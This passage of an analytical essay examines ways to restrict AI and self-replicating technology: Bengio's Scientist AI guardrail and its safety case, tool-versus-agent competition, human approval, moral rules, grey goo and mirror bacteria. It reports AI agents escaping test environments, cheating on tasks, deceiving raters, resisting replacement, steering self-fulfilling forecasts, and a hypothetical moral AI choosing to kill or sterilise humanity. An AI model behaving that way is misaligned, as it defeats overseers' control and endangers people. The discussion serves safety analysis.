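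Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, replied in the same year that this works for maps because people can understand a route at a glance. A plan for curing a disease might have millions of consequences, so the tool would have to select a few to display. It could select well only if it already had a good model of what people care about. Otherwise, its summary could mislead people into approving a plan they had not really chosen.

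Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers a way to limit the scope of an AI's plans. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. To develop a vaccine, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third design the trial. Some services would develop new ones, so AI research could become automated without any one system pursuing a long-term goal. Dividing the work among services would make the parts easier to inspect and replace, but it would not necessarily make the whole safe, since Critch and Krueger's prepotent system could be a collection of such services.

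### Why present training produces goals that nobody chose

Most leading AI developers have instead built agents. In several incidents in 2026, such agents escaped their test environments or cheated on their tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, then looked for the causes in how companies train them. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes two stages of training that could each give a system goals its developers never specified.

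In the first stage, the system learns to imitate human writing. People wrote those texts while pursuing goals, including survival and control over their circumstances, and the system learns the patterns that go with such goals. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the system to make rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward correct answers to checkable problems, success at tasks involving software tools, and answers that human raters like. Rewarding answers that raters like can teach a system to deceive, because raters often prefer flattery to the truth and cannot penalise a scheme they fail to notice. Rewarding success also favours whatever helps with almost any task, such as staying switched on. When several agents have overlapping goals, it favours communication and cooperation.

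Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, imitation and reinforcement learning would each produce self-preservation, so finding it in a finished system does not show which stage it came from. A developer who gave up reinforcement learning but kept imitation might still end up with a system that resists being replaced.

### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio wrote with twelve colleagues, proposes a design called Scientist AI that uses neither imitation nor rewards for results. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. LawZero starts from the principle that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome over another.

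The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what caused the data it is given, and assigns each theory a probability based on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true given everything the theories imply. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. The system also distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true". If a web page says a drug is safe, the system records that someone made the claim, and treats the drug's safety as one of several possible explanations for it, along with the manufacturer's wish to sell the drug.

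To use Scientist AI as a guardrail, a developer would have it check each action that an agent proposes. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The guardrail would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over the theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

Suppose the theory that the patch only fixes a bug has a probability of 95 per cent, and the theory that it also disables an alarm has a probability of 5 per cent. The chance of harm is 0.1 per cent under the first theory and 40 per cent under the second, so the weighted average is about 2.1 per cent. If the developer has set the limit at 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would have allowed it.

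The guardrail can detect only the dangers its theories cover, so it could miss a dangerous action proposed by an agent with more knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. *AI Safety* also calls for independent verification and operational controls around the guardrail.

The first versions will fall short of the full design. Bengio and colleagues plan to start by adapting an existing leading model, already trained on human text in the usual way, and to train a system from scratch only later. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the first working products are due in 2027 and will first be used to block risky actions by models such as Claude and Gemini.

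### LawZero's safety case

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was now "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. In July LawZero published the formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that training is very unlikely to make the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI dangerous.

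Their main requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers. But developers may not, for example, release two versions and keep the one whose predictions proved more accurate, since its answers might have influenced the events it predicted.

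A simple model in the paper shows what this rules out. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecast affects the odds. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 5 would push it up from anywhere below 5 and down from anywhere above. Consequence invariance requires any push at one position to be matched by an opposite push at the mirror-image position, so a predictor that pushes up at 3 must push down at −3. Steering towards 5 is therefore impossible, because it would mean pushing up at both. Steering towards zero would still satisfy the rule, as Bengio and colleagues note, so the strength of the protection depends on the symmetries of the situation.

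The central theorem limits the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail switched on:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If we set up the predictor at random an enormous number of times and grouped the results by how far their answers were from the ideal ones, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share.

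Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each user. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

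The theorem does not assume independence, but the example makes R look much smaller than it may be. Mistakes in a neural network often have a common source. If one wrong belief, such as that users who joke about suicide are never at risk, produced all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1 per cent. C is uncertain too, because training might happen to favour a feature correlated with danger. If R were one in a trillion and C were 100 billion, the limit would be 10 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none would not prove it.

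The argument also depends on several conditions outside the theorem:

- Some process must sort raw text into facts and attributed claims. The paper gives requirements for this process but no finished algorithm.
- Nobody may have rigged the training data or the system's starting assumptions.
- A perfectly honest predictor with the same data would have to recognise the relevant dangers well enough for the guardrail to work.
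- Withholding an answer must be the safe option.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with the answer released and with it withheld, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise them too much. On this scale, going from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 counts about as much as going from 10 per cent to 53 per cent, which suits rare disasters such as extinction. But to avoid infinite values, the formula replaces every probability below a fixed floor with the floor. If the floor were one in 10,000, the guardrail would miss an answer that raised the chance of extinction from one in a billion to one in 20,000. Designers would have to set the floor far lower to catch such increases.

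LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. It also lists what its argument does not cover, including deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the predictor. Excluding honest mistakes is a serious limitation, because a single wrong assurance that an engineered virus cannot spread might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and leave testing their assumptions to future work. The safety case is a reason to build and test the system, and it makes hidden goals less likely if its conditions hold, but it is not yet evidence about how a real system behaves.

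### How a predictor could become an agent

Even a system that only answers questions (often called an oracle) affects the world, because people act on its answers. If developers rewarded it for long-run accuracy, one good strategy would be to give answers that make the world more predictable. Publishing a forecast can also make it true. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that the bank is sound may keep it open. Either forecast would then be correct, so the system could choose between them based on a hidden preference without losing accuracy.

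Scientist AI's designers have two remedies for self-fulfilling forecasts. They can ask for a forecast about an imagined world in which nobody reads the answer, or they can let separate code choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit. They are less sure about goals that might form inside the network without showing in its explanations. Bengio and colleagues require the system to state its reasoning and assign each statement a probability, but they accept that it might hold beliefs it cannot express that way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that building honesty into AI would also make it safe, which is plausible for what the system can put into words.

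Training cannot prevent someone from using an honest predictor as part of an agent. A user can ask what a ruthless and brilliant strategist would do next, and then do it. A programmer can automate this with a wrapper, a short program that asks for the best next action, carries it out, reports what happened and asks again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this danger and proposes that another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, but a thief who stole the software could leave the screening out. A predictor with a wrapper is an agent, so Kovarik and colleagues' argument that powerful agents will escape their restrictions applies again. How long the restriction lasts therefore depends on how well security and law control who has the software.

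### The competition from agents

People have strong reasons to add the wrapper. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools. Agents are more useful because they do not have to wait for a person. A bank whose trading program needed human approval for every trade would lose money to one whose program traded by itself. Agents should also become more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, calculations and experiments.

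Scientist AI partly answers the claim about intelligence. A predictor can estimate how much each experiment would reveal, and people or a fixed rule can then pick the most informative one, so scientific discovery may not need an agent with goals. But a rule for picking experiments covers only a small part of what companies want from agents, and it does not address Branwen's point about speed.

Evidence on what agents can do increasingly supports Branwen's view. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task an agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In an October talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) cited METR's finding that this length had doubled every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the length by 3.3 each year, and doubling every four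 months multiplies it by 8. By late 2026, leading agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Approving every command in such a task would use up much of the time saved.

An agent that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for work where failure is serious, and METR's measure relies mainly on easily checked software tasks. In other fields, people may want to keep more control for their own sake. Still, the commercial pressure is enormous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and concludes that only global coordination can end the race to build it. LawZero started with $40 million from donors. If its guardrail must be at least as capable as the agents it checks, LawZero has to keep up with the richest companies in the field or persuade them to build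 the guardrail themselves.

### The case against full autonomy

Even if AI agents are inevitable, developers could refuse to build the most autonomous kind. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control the AI model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which branch of a program to run, then which tools to use, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for instance, leave out any means of contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own functions can give itself abilities that its developers never considered.

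Mitchell and colleagues searched research papers, industry surveys and product marketing for claims about agents, and sorted them under values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that some benefits, including speed and help for users, grow with autonomy, but so do risks to safety, security and privacy. The underlying model's errors can also build up over many steps. They see no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy and recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and realised the mistake.

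This is a survey of claims, so it shows where the risks lie but doesn't measure their size. Mitchell and colleagues mention the opposing view that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Feng and colleagues give that view some support, noting that users could make the result worse by intervening when information is too complex for them to follow. They also think fully autonomous agents may be justifiable in a closed environment.

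It is also unclear which agents count as fully autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that none are in operation yet, which may be true of agents that work without any oversight. But many programming assistants already write and run new code, which puts them on the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale unless limits on their permissions count as human control. A ban would have to specify which limits are enough.

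### Approval by habit

Keeping a person in control usually means that the agent asks for their approval, as at Feng and colleagues' fourth level. They worry that users who have lost interest will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent with bad goals could gradually lead such users to approve riskier requests. They raise this as an open question and offer no data.

Research on older automation suggests they are right to worry. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), reviewed experiments in which people monitored automatic systems while doing other work. People overlooked failures when they were busy and the system was usually right. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice did not prevent it. An agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 creates these conditions.

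Even a careful approver can miss a harmful request when there are many of them. If a person catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and an agent makes 20, the chance of catching them all is 12 per cent, assuming that each is caught or missed independently. The approver in the 1980 false alarm had information from separate systems, which users of AI agents often lack. Someone who sees only the agent's account of a proposed action has little to check it against.

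Developers could have agents ask for approval less often and give more information with each request. An automatic guardrail could handle routine requests and send a person only the few that look dangerous. But the guardrail would then control which decisions reach a person, and Feng and colleagues note that it is hard to tell reliably which actions are consequential. Human approval is useful for rare decisions when there is time to think, but it is a weak defence against a capable agent that makes many requests quickly.

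### Moral rules instead of restrictions

Developers could try to give an AI system good morals and let it choose, instead of restricting its choices. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D’Alessandro argues that a system could follow a respectable moral theory and still threaten human survival. The paper focuses on deontology, the family of theories in which some acts are wrong even if they have good results, because deontology is popular and seems cautious about causing harm.

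Caution about causing harm creates the danger. Many deontologists hold that reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing that pain is permissible only when the pleasure is vastly greater, and in a typical life it isn't, then having children is wrong.

A system that accepted this argument might refuse to help with fertility treatment. D'Alessandro describes a worse possibility, in which the system expects people to use it one day to settle other galaxies, bringing 10²³ or more new beings into existence. Some philosophers think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to stop itself from committing greater wrongs later. By that reasoning, the system should painlessly kill or disable the ten billion people who might use it that way.

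Many deontologists would reply that nobody may kill innocent people even to prevent their own future wrongs. D’Alessandro answers that a system with this view might still consider it permissible to sterilise everyone. Another reply is that people usually give up a theory when they find that it recommends extinction. D’Alessandro agrees but doubts that we can rely on AI systems to show the same common sense. The argument also assumes that engineers can install whatever moral principles they like, while present training gives a model a mixture of human attitudes rather than one theory applied without exception, so the scenario is not a forecast. It does show that a developer who builds a system that behaves morally cannot assume that the system is safe.

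Adding a rule such as "never kill people" does not easily solve the problem. Almost any act has some chance of leading to a death, so a system that avoided every such chance could do almost nothing. A rule that forbids only acts above a certain level of risk gives no guidance when every option exceeds that level, as when a system must choose between a thousand deaths and extinction. LawZero's guardrail has the same difficulty. It compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding is dangerous need a separate analysis.

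### Willing servants

All these designs assume that it is acceptable for people to decide what an AI system wants. The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) for any system that is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake. Bales argues that if such systems existed, designing them to serve people willingly would violate their autonomy. They might be content and never ask for anything else, but their makers would have designed them to be content.

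Steve Petersen had defended the opposite view in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). He argued that a robot that loves doing laundry gets to do what it loves, and that it would not exist if its makers had not wanted clean clothes. People do not choose their deepest desires either, which come from their genes and upbringing. But good parents do not shape a child's desires for their own convenience, which weakens the comparison. Sparrow's objection to the God Machine also applies here, because whoever designs a servant's wishes holds power over it even if they never give an order.

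A developer could try to avoid the problem by building a predictor with no wishes to override. This works if a being without its own aims has no autonomy to violate. The predictor might still matter morally for another reason, for example because it could feel pain.

D'Alessandro's first reason for putting safety ahead of morality in AI design is that people can usually reverse a safety measure, but not extinction. If we restrict AI systems now and later learn that they are moral patients, we can give them more freedom. This is a good reply when the restriction is a requirement to ask for approval, since we can drop the requirement. It is weaker when the restriction lies in what the system wants. A willing servant would not want to be changed, so anyone who tried to free it would have to override its wishes a second time.

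## Forbidding self-replicating machines and organisms

Limits on choice fail if they miss one dangerous agent who has the means to kill everyone. Restricting technology takes away the means instead. The most important means to restrict are those that copy themselves because, as the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, one self-copying robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

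### The arithmetic of copying

An attacker whose weapons can't copy themselves has to make and deliver each one. Even in Bostrom's thought experiment about an easily made nuclear bomb, it would take a few hundred people to ruin civilisation. With a replicator, the attacker has to make only the first copy. That copy makes a second, the two become four, and they keep doubling, using raw material from their surroundings.

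After n doublings, one gram has become 2ⁿ grams. All living things together contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁷ grams, so the number of doublings it takes to match them is:

n = log₂(5.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 59

The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes each, 59 doublings take just under 20 hours. Starting with a kilogram instead of a gram saves only ten doublings, or three hours and twenty minutes, so a larger initial stock gives little advantage. Ten doublings before the end, the replicators have used only 0.1 per cent of the carbon, and anyone who first notices them then has three hours and twenty minutes to respond.

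Joy was just as worried about who could start the process. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes have usually been large. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put mass destruction within reach of small groups that needed only the right knowledge. Self-replication therefore increases the number of powerful agents as well as the damage each could do.

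### What would slow a replicator down

Bacteria have been doubling for billions of years without consuming the Earth, so something must limit their growth. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) worked out what would slow down self-replicating machines. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas imagined robots of about 70 million atoms each, built largely of diamond-like carbon, that used living matter as both raw material and fuel. If each could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single robot could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

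Several things would get in the way:

- **Distance.** Robots drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the globe. From 10,000 evenly spaced places they would need six hours, so distance slows an accident much more than a planned attack.
- **Energy.** The plants on a square metre of land hold about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. But diamond stores more energy than living matter does, so the robots might run out of fuel before they ran out of carbon.
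- **Nutrients.** Some published designs contain about 40 times as much sulphur by weight as the human body. Robots built that way would spend most of their time waiting for sulphur.
- **Regrowth.** Plants grow back. A slow replicator would have to remove somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass a year to outpace them.

Freitas considered waste heat the tightest limit on how fast the robots could copy themselves. Building a kilogram of robot would release about 100 megajoules, and robots copying themselves at full speed would boil the water in their food and set fire to the rest. If they copied slowly enough to avoid notice, holding global warming to about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. This conclusion depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. With a process a thousand times more efficient, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes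 without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design close to that efficient, and pointed out that plants, despite their long evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

Natural microbes also have enemies, including viruses and other microbes that eat them. A new kind of machine would have no natural enemies, so people would have to build some. For solar-powered robots that multiplied in the air and blocked the sun, Freitas calculated that about three and a half hours would pass between the first measurable dimming and complete cover. The remedy would be a fleet of cleaning robots with nets, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites. An attacker might also let robots multiply unnoticed, then switch them from copying to killing. To catch that early, Freitas imagined 10²¹ tiny inspection robots visiting every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year.

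Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario early enough for a defence. But somebody would have to build the defence beforehand, which in the airborne case means keeping a million launch sites ready for an event that may never happen. Freitas also called for an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves.

### From self-reproducing automata to relinquishment

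The theory of self-replicating machines predates the fear of them. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to reproduce: a constructor that can build whatever a description specifies, a description of the entire machine, and a copier that duplicates descriptions. The constructor follows the description to build a second machine. The copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it and puts the duplicate inside the new machine, which can now reproduce in the same way. Cells turned out to use DNA both as instructions to follow and as a description to copy.

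*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces one of the earliest scientific warnings about such machines to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" that grew into an industrial complex able to build cities, and thought that using it unwisely would quickly lead to ecological disaster. Eric Drexler made the danger famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would assemble products atom by atom. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this the grey goo problem. Drexler proposed an active shield as a defense, a kind of immune system for the biosphere.

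Joy thought the shield would be as dangerous as the threat it guarded against, because it might attack the biosphere by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Joy also considered escape into space, but that would leave most people behind and might take the danger along. Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice left, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as well as the building of machines. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Joy expected atom-by-atom assemblers within about 20 years. More than 26 years later nobody has built one, but Joy's argument does not depend on the date.

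The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, shared Joy's fear but disagreed with his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the real dispute was over how much to give up. Nanotechnology results from countless efforts to make things smaller, most of them with harmless aims, so a government could not close it down like a single project. Abandoning a whole field would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. Kurzweil therefore favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, under which engineers would give up machines that can copy themselves in nature and continue with nearly everything else.

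Kurzweil took some comfort from how quickly defences had evolved against computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He put the damage from viruses at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, and he expected a much stronger response to anything deadly. But antivirus companies learned from thousands of successful attacks, and no one would be left to learn from an attack that killed everyone. Average past damage is also the wrong measure of a danger that lies almost entirely in the worst case. Kurzweil's argument for a narrow ban is much better than his argument for relying on defence.

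### Machines that need outside help to copy themselves

A narrow ban must define what it forbids. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, began drafting a definition at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. This definition is close to von Neumann's list. It also suggests a compromise, because a machine that lacks an essential part can copy itself only while somebody supplies that part.

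| Safeguard | What the machine lacks | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast control | Its own instructions, which arrive in coded transmissions | Someone hijacks the transmitter or stores the instructions on board |
| Artificial "vitamin" | A substance that does not exist in nature | Someone supplies the substance or redesigns the machine to work without it |
| Encrypted blueprint | A usable blueprint after any copying error, so it cannot evolve | A designer alters the blueprint on purpose |
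| Factory-bound tools | Any ability to work outside the factory | Someone builds a self-contained version |

The last row comes from *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler. It describes a factory in which small specialised tools, each fixed in place, would make parts, and larger tools would join them, as on an assembly line. The factory could make huge numbers of products, and even the parts of another factory, without containing anything that could function on its own. Jacobstein compares a tool removed from such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler added that such systems would be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones, and complained that fear of grey goo had hampered rational debate.

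If Phoenix and Drexler are right, manufacturers would lose almost nothing under a ban on free-living replicators. Freitas and Merkle say much the same about medicine. A device for use in the body would be smaller and simpler if a factory made it and a doctor injected it, and they doubt that any regulator would approve one that could multiply inside a patient.

All four safeguards work best against accidents. They don't remove the capability, and Jacobstein accepts that a determined group could, with considerable difficulty, turn a dependent machine into a free-living one. A ban on the capability is meant to stop that group as well. Jacobstein objects that a ban could be 99.99 per cent effective and still leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored the ban. In Sotos's model, however, a restriction that removes 99.99 per cent of the hazard reduces the risk over a century to 1 per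 cent. That result holds only if the evaders are a random sample of engineers. If they are mostly the people who want to use the weapon, the ban achieves very little.

Neither approach has become law. The Foresight guidelines are voluntary, and under the 2006 version researchers, companies and governments are meant to score themselves from 0 to 5. Their model was the American rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed without being required to. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. Freitas and Merkle record that the final act called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

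### Mirror life

Biologists now face a similar choice about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, but scientists might one day construct it.

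In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should. Some of them had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had initially doubted that it could be very dangerous. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reason as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules do not fit. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that the body uses to alert its immune cells, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies.
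2. Bacteria constantly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and immune defences normally clear them. Mirror bacteria might simply multiply.
3. An intruder that meets little resistance does not need special adaptations to its host. The same bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants.
4. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work on them either. They could persist in the environment, spread with the animals they infected, and expose people again and again.

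If this is right, mirror bacteria would escape the enemies that limit ordinary bacteria. But they would find some natural nutrients hard to use, because many nutrients are handed. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this but think many environments would contain enough usable food. The most important scientific uncertainty is probably whether safety from predators would make up for a poorer diet, and nobody can settle this directly without making the organism.

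The claim is also weaker than a prediction of human extinction. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, quotes the technical report behind Adamala and colleagues' article, which warns that mirror organisms could drive vulnerable species to extinction. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people in some places, but nobody could spread such defences through every ecosystem. The loss of most crops and wild plants would easily meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but it is much less clear whether the last few thousand people would die too.

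Scientists disagree about how seriously to take the threat of mirror life. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one expert was "terrified" and another was not worried at all, because no one had come close to making it. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara that a living mirror cell would need a parallel set of enzymes, membranes and genes that all worked together. He said nobody knows whether such cells would be stable or competitive outside controlled conditions.

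Mirror life would be hard to make, which suggests it will come late but doesn't show that it would be harmless. Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. The biologist Jack Szostak, one of the 38, says there that it is probably a long way off, but that if only a few of the steps prove hard, "who knows?" A long delay helps a ban, because few people have careers or money invested in work that has barely begun.

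### Where to draw the line

Safeguards that might be good enough for machines look much weaker for organisms. Kurzweil noted that broadcast control is impossible in ordinary biology, because cells carry their own instructions. Biologists can make a microbe depend on a substance absent from nature, the equivalent of the artificial vitamin, but evolution or human error could defeat that. Laboratories with the strictest containment still have accidents. Adamala and colleagues also warn that once a crippled mirror bacterium existed, someone could remove its safeguards comparatively easily. They therefore want to forbid even versions designed to be safe.

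Forbidding mirror life is hard because useful research leads toward it. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, which makes them promising as drugs. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts to understand how life works. Neither line of research makes mirror life by itself, but Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that some experts fear what could happen if both succeed.

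Adamala and colleagues would not restrict most of this work. They recommend that nobody permit or fund research whose goal is a mirror bacterium, and that governments also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a cell. They suggest that authorities consider monitoring sales of some of the ingredients. Anyone who tried to make a mirror bacterium would then face several difficult, slow and expensive steps. They call for regular review because the limits will have to change as science makes those steps easier.

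By late 2026 most of the official activity consisted of advice:

- The British government published an expert note in 2025, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *mirror life* page recommends to its forecasters.
- The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of experts formed around the issue, warned at the end of 2025 that other kinds of bioscience might open the way to mirror life, as Ireland reports.
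- The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that falling costs could widen the range of people who might try.
- The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of an American workshop that the fund had requested, separates mirror molecules from mirror cells able to live and replicate by themselves.
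- Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advised the United States to start work on legislation and treaties now, because they take so long.

None of these documents makes anything illegal, and the scientists' own restraint may matter more for now. Ireland reports that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but that no group is now known to be trying to create a mirror organism. This is roughly what Kurzweil meant by fine-grained relinquishment, and scientists have chosen it before the technology exists. It is still a weak test of whether relinquishment can last, because a technology that is decades away and has few uses is much easier to give up than a profitable one that already works.

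### What a ban would cost, and what it would miss

The most common objection is that bans would lead to deaths. Kurzweil asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling every bioengineered treatment because someone might misuse the technology. This is a strong objection to abandoning biotechnology but a weak one to forbidding mirror bacteria, because their most plausible use would be making mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. Each proposed ban has to be judged by what benefits it would prevent and whether they could be obtained in other ways. Freitas and Merkle point out that civilisation already depends on things that replicate, including the microbes that make beer, so a law against all self-replication would be absurd.

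A ban may also be hard to write because the same equipment can be used for good or harm. Jacobstein says that molecular manufacturing is more like chemistry than like chemical weapons, so treaties should restrict particular weapons and not the underlying technology. That works if the dangerous step comes late and is easy to recognise, but it works badly if an ordinary factory is only one small change away from a replicator, because an inspector would have to notice the change in time.

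The most serious practical problem with a ban is that work could continue in secret. Freitas and Merkle argue that trying to block molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise build defences. The treaty against biological weapons gives some support to the claim that a ban would fail. According to Jacobstein, it "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better, but mainly because the materials are rare, whereas self-replicating machines could be built from carbon, which is abundant.

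The second claim holds only where a defence is possible. Freitas gives reasons to think that people could defend against grey goo, so a ban on all nanotechnology research could leave them helpless against someone who broke it. But Adamala and colleagues think no defence could stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems, and that scientists can study detection and treatment with harmless mirror molecules instead of the organism itself. If they are right, delaying mirror bacteria is worth more than being the first to develop them. States also have less to gain from breaking a ban, since a state that released mirror bacteria would infect its own people and crops. That does not deter someone who wants to kill everyone, or a careless scientist. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the 38, told AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, that everyone needs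 to agree on how to proceed because an accidental escape could devastate the entire world. Whether inspectors could detect a hidden programme is a question of enforcement.

Finally, a ban on new replicators would not prevent many other kinds of catastrophe. Natural bacteria and viruses already copy themselves, evolve quickly and are, as Jacobstein notes, readily available. Nuclear war and the industrial expansion that Critch and Krueger describe don't require replicators, and factories like those Phoenix and Drexler propose could make conventional weapons cheaply and in enormous numbers. These last three threats require a state, a large company or something equally powerful. A ban on replicators would do nothing about the most powerful agents, but it would still be valuable because it would keep individuals and small groups from gaining the power to kill everyone. In Sotos's model, civilisation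 lasts far longer when fewer agents have that power.

### Self-replicating space probes

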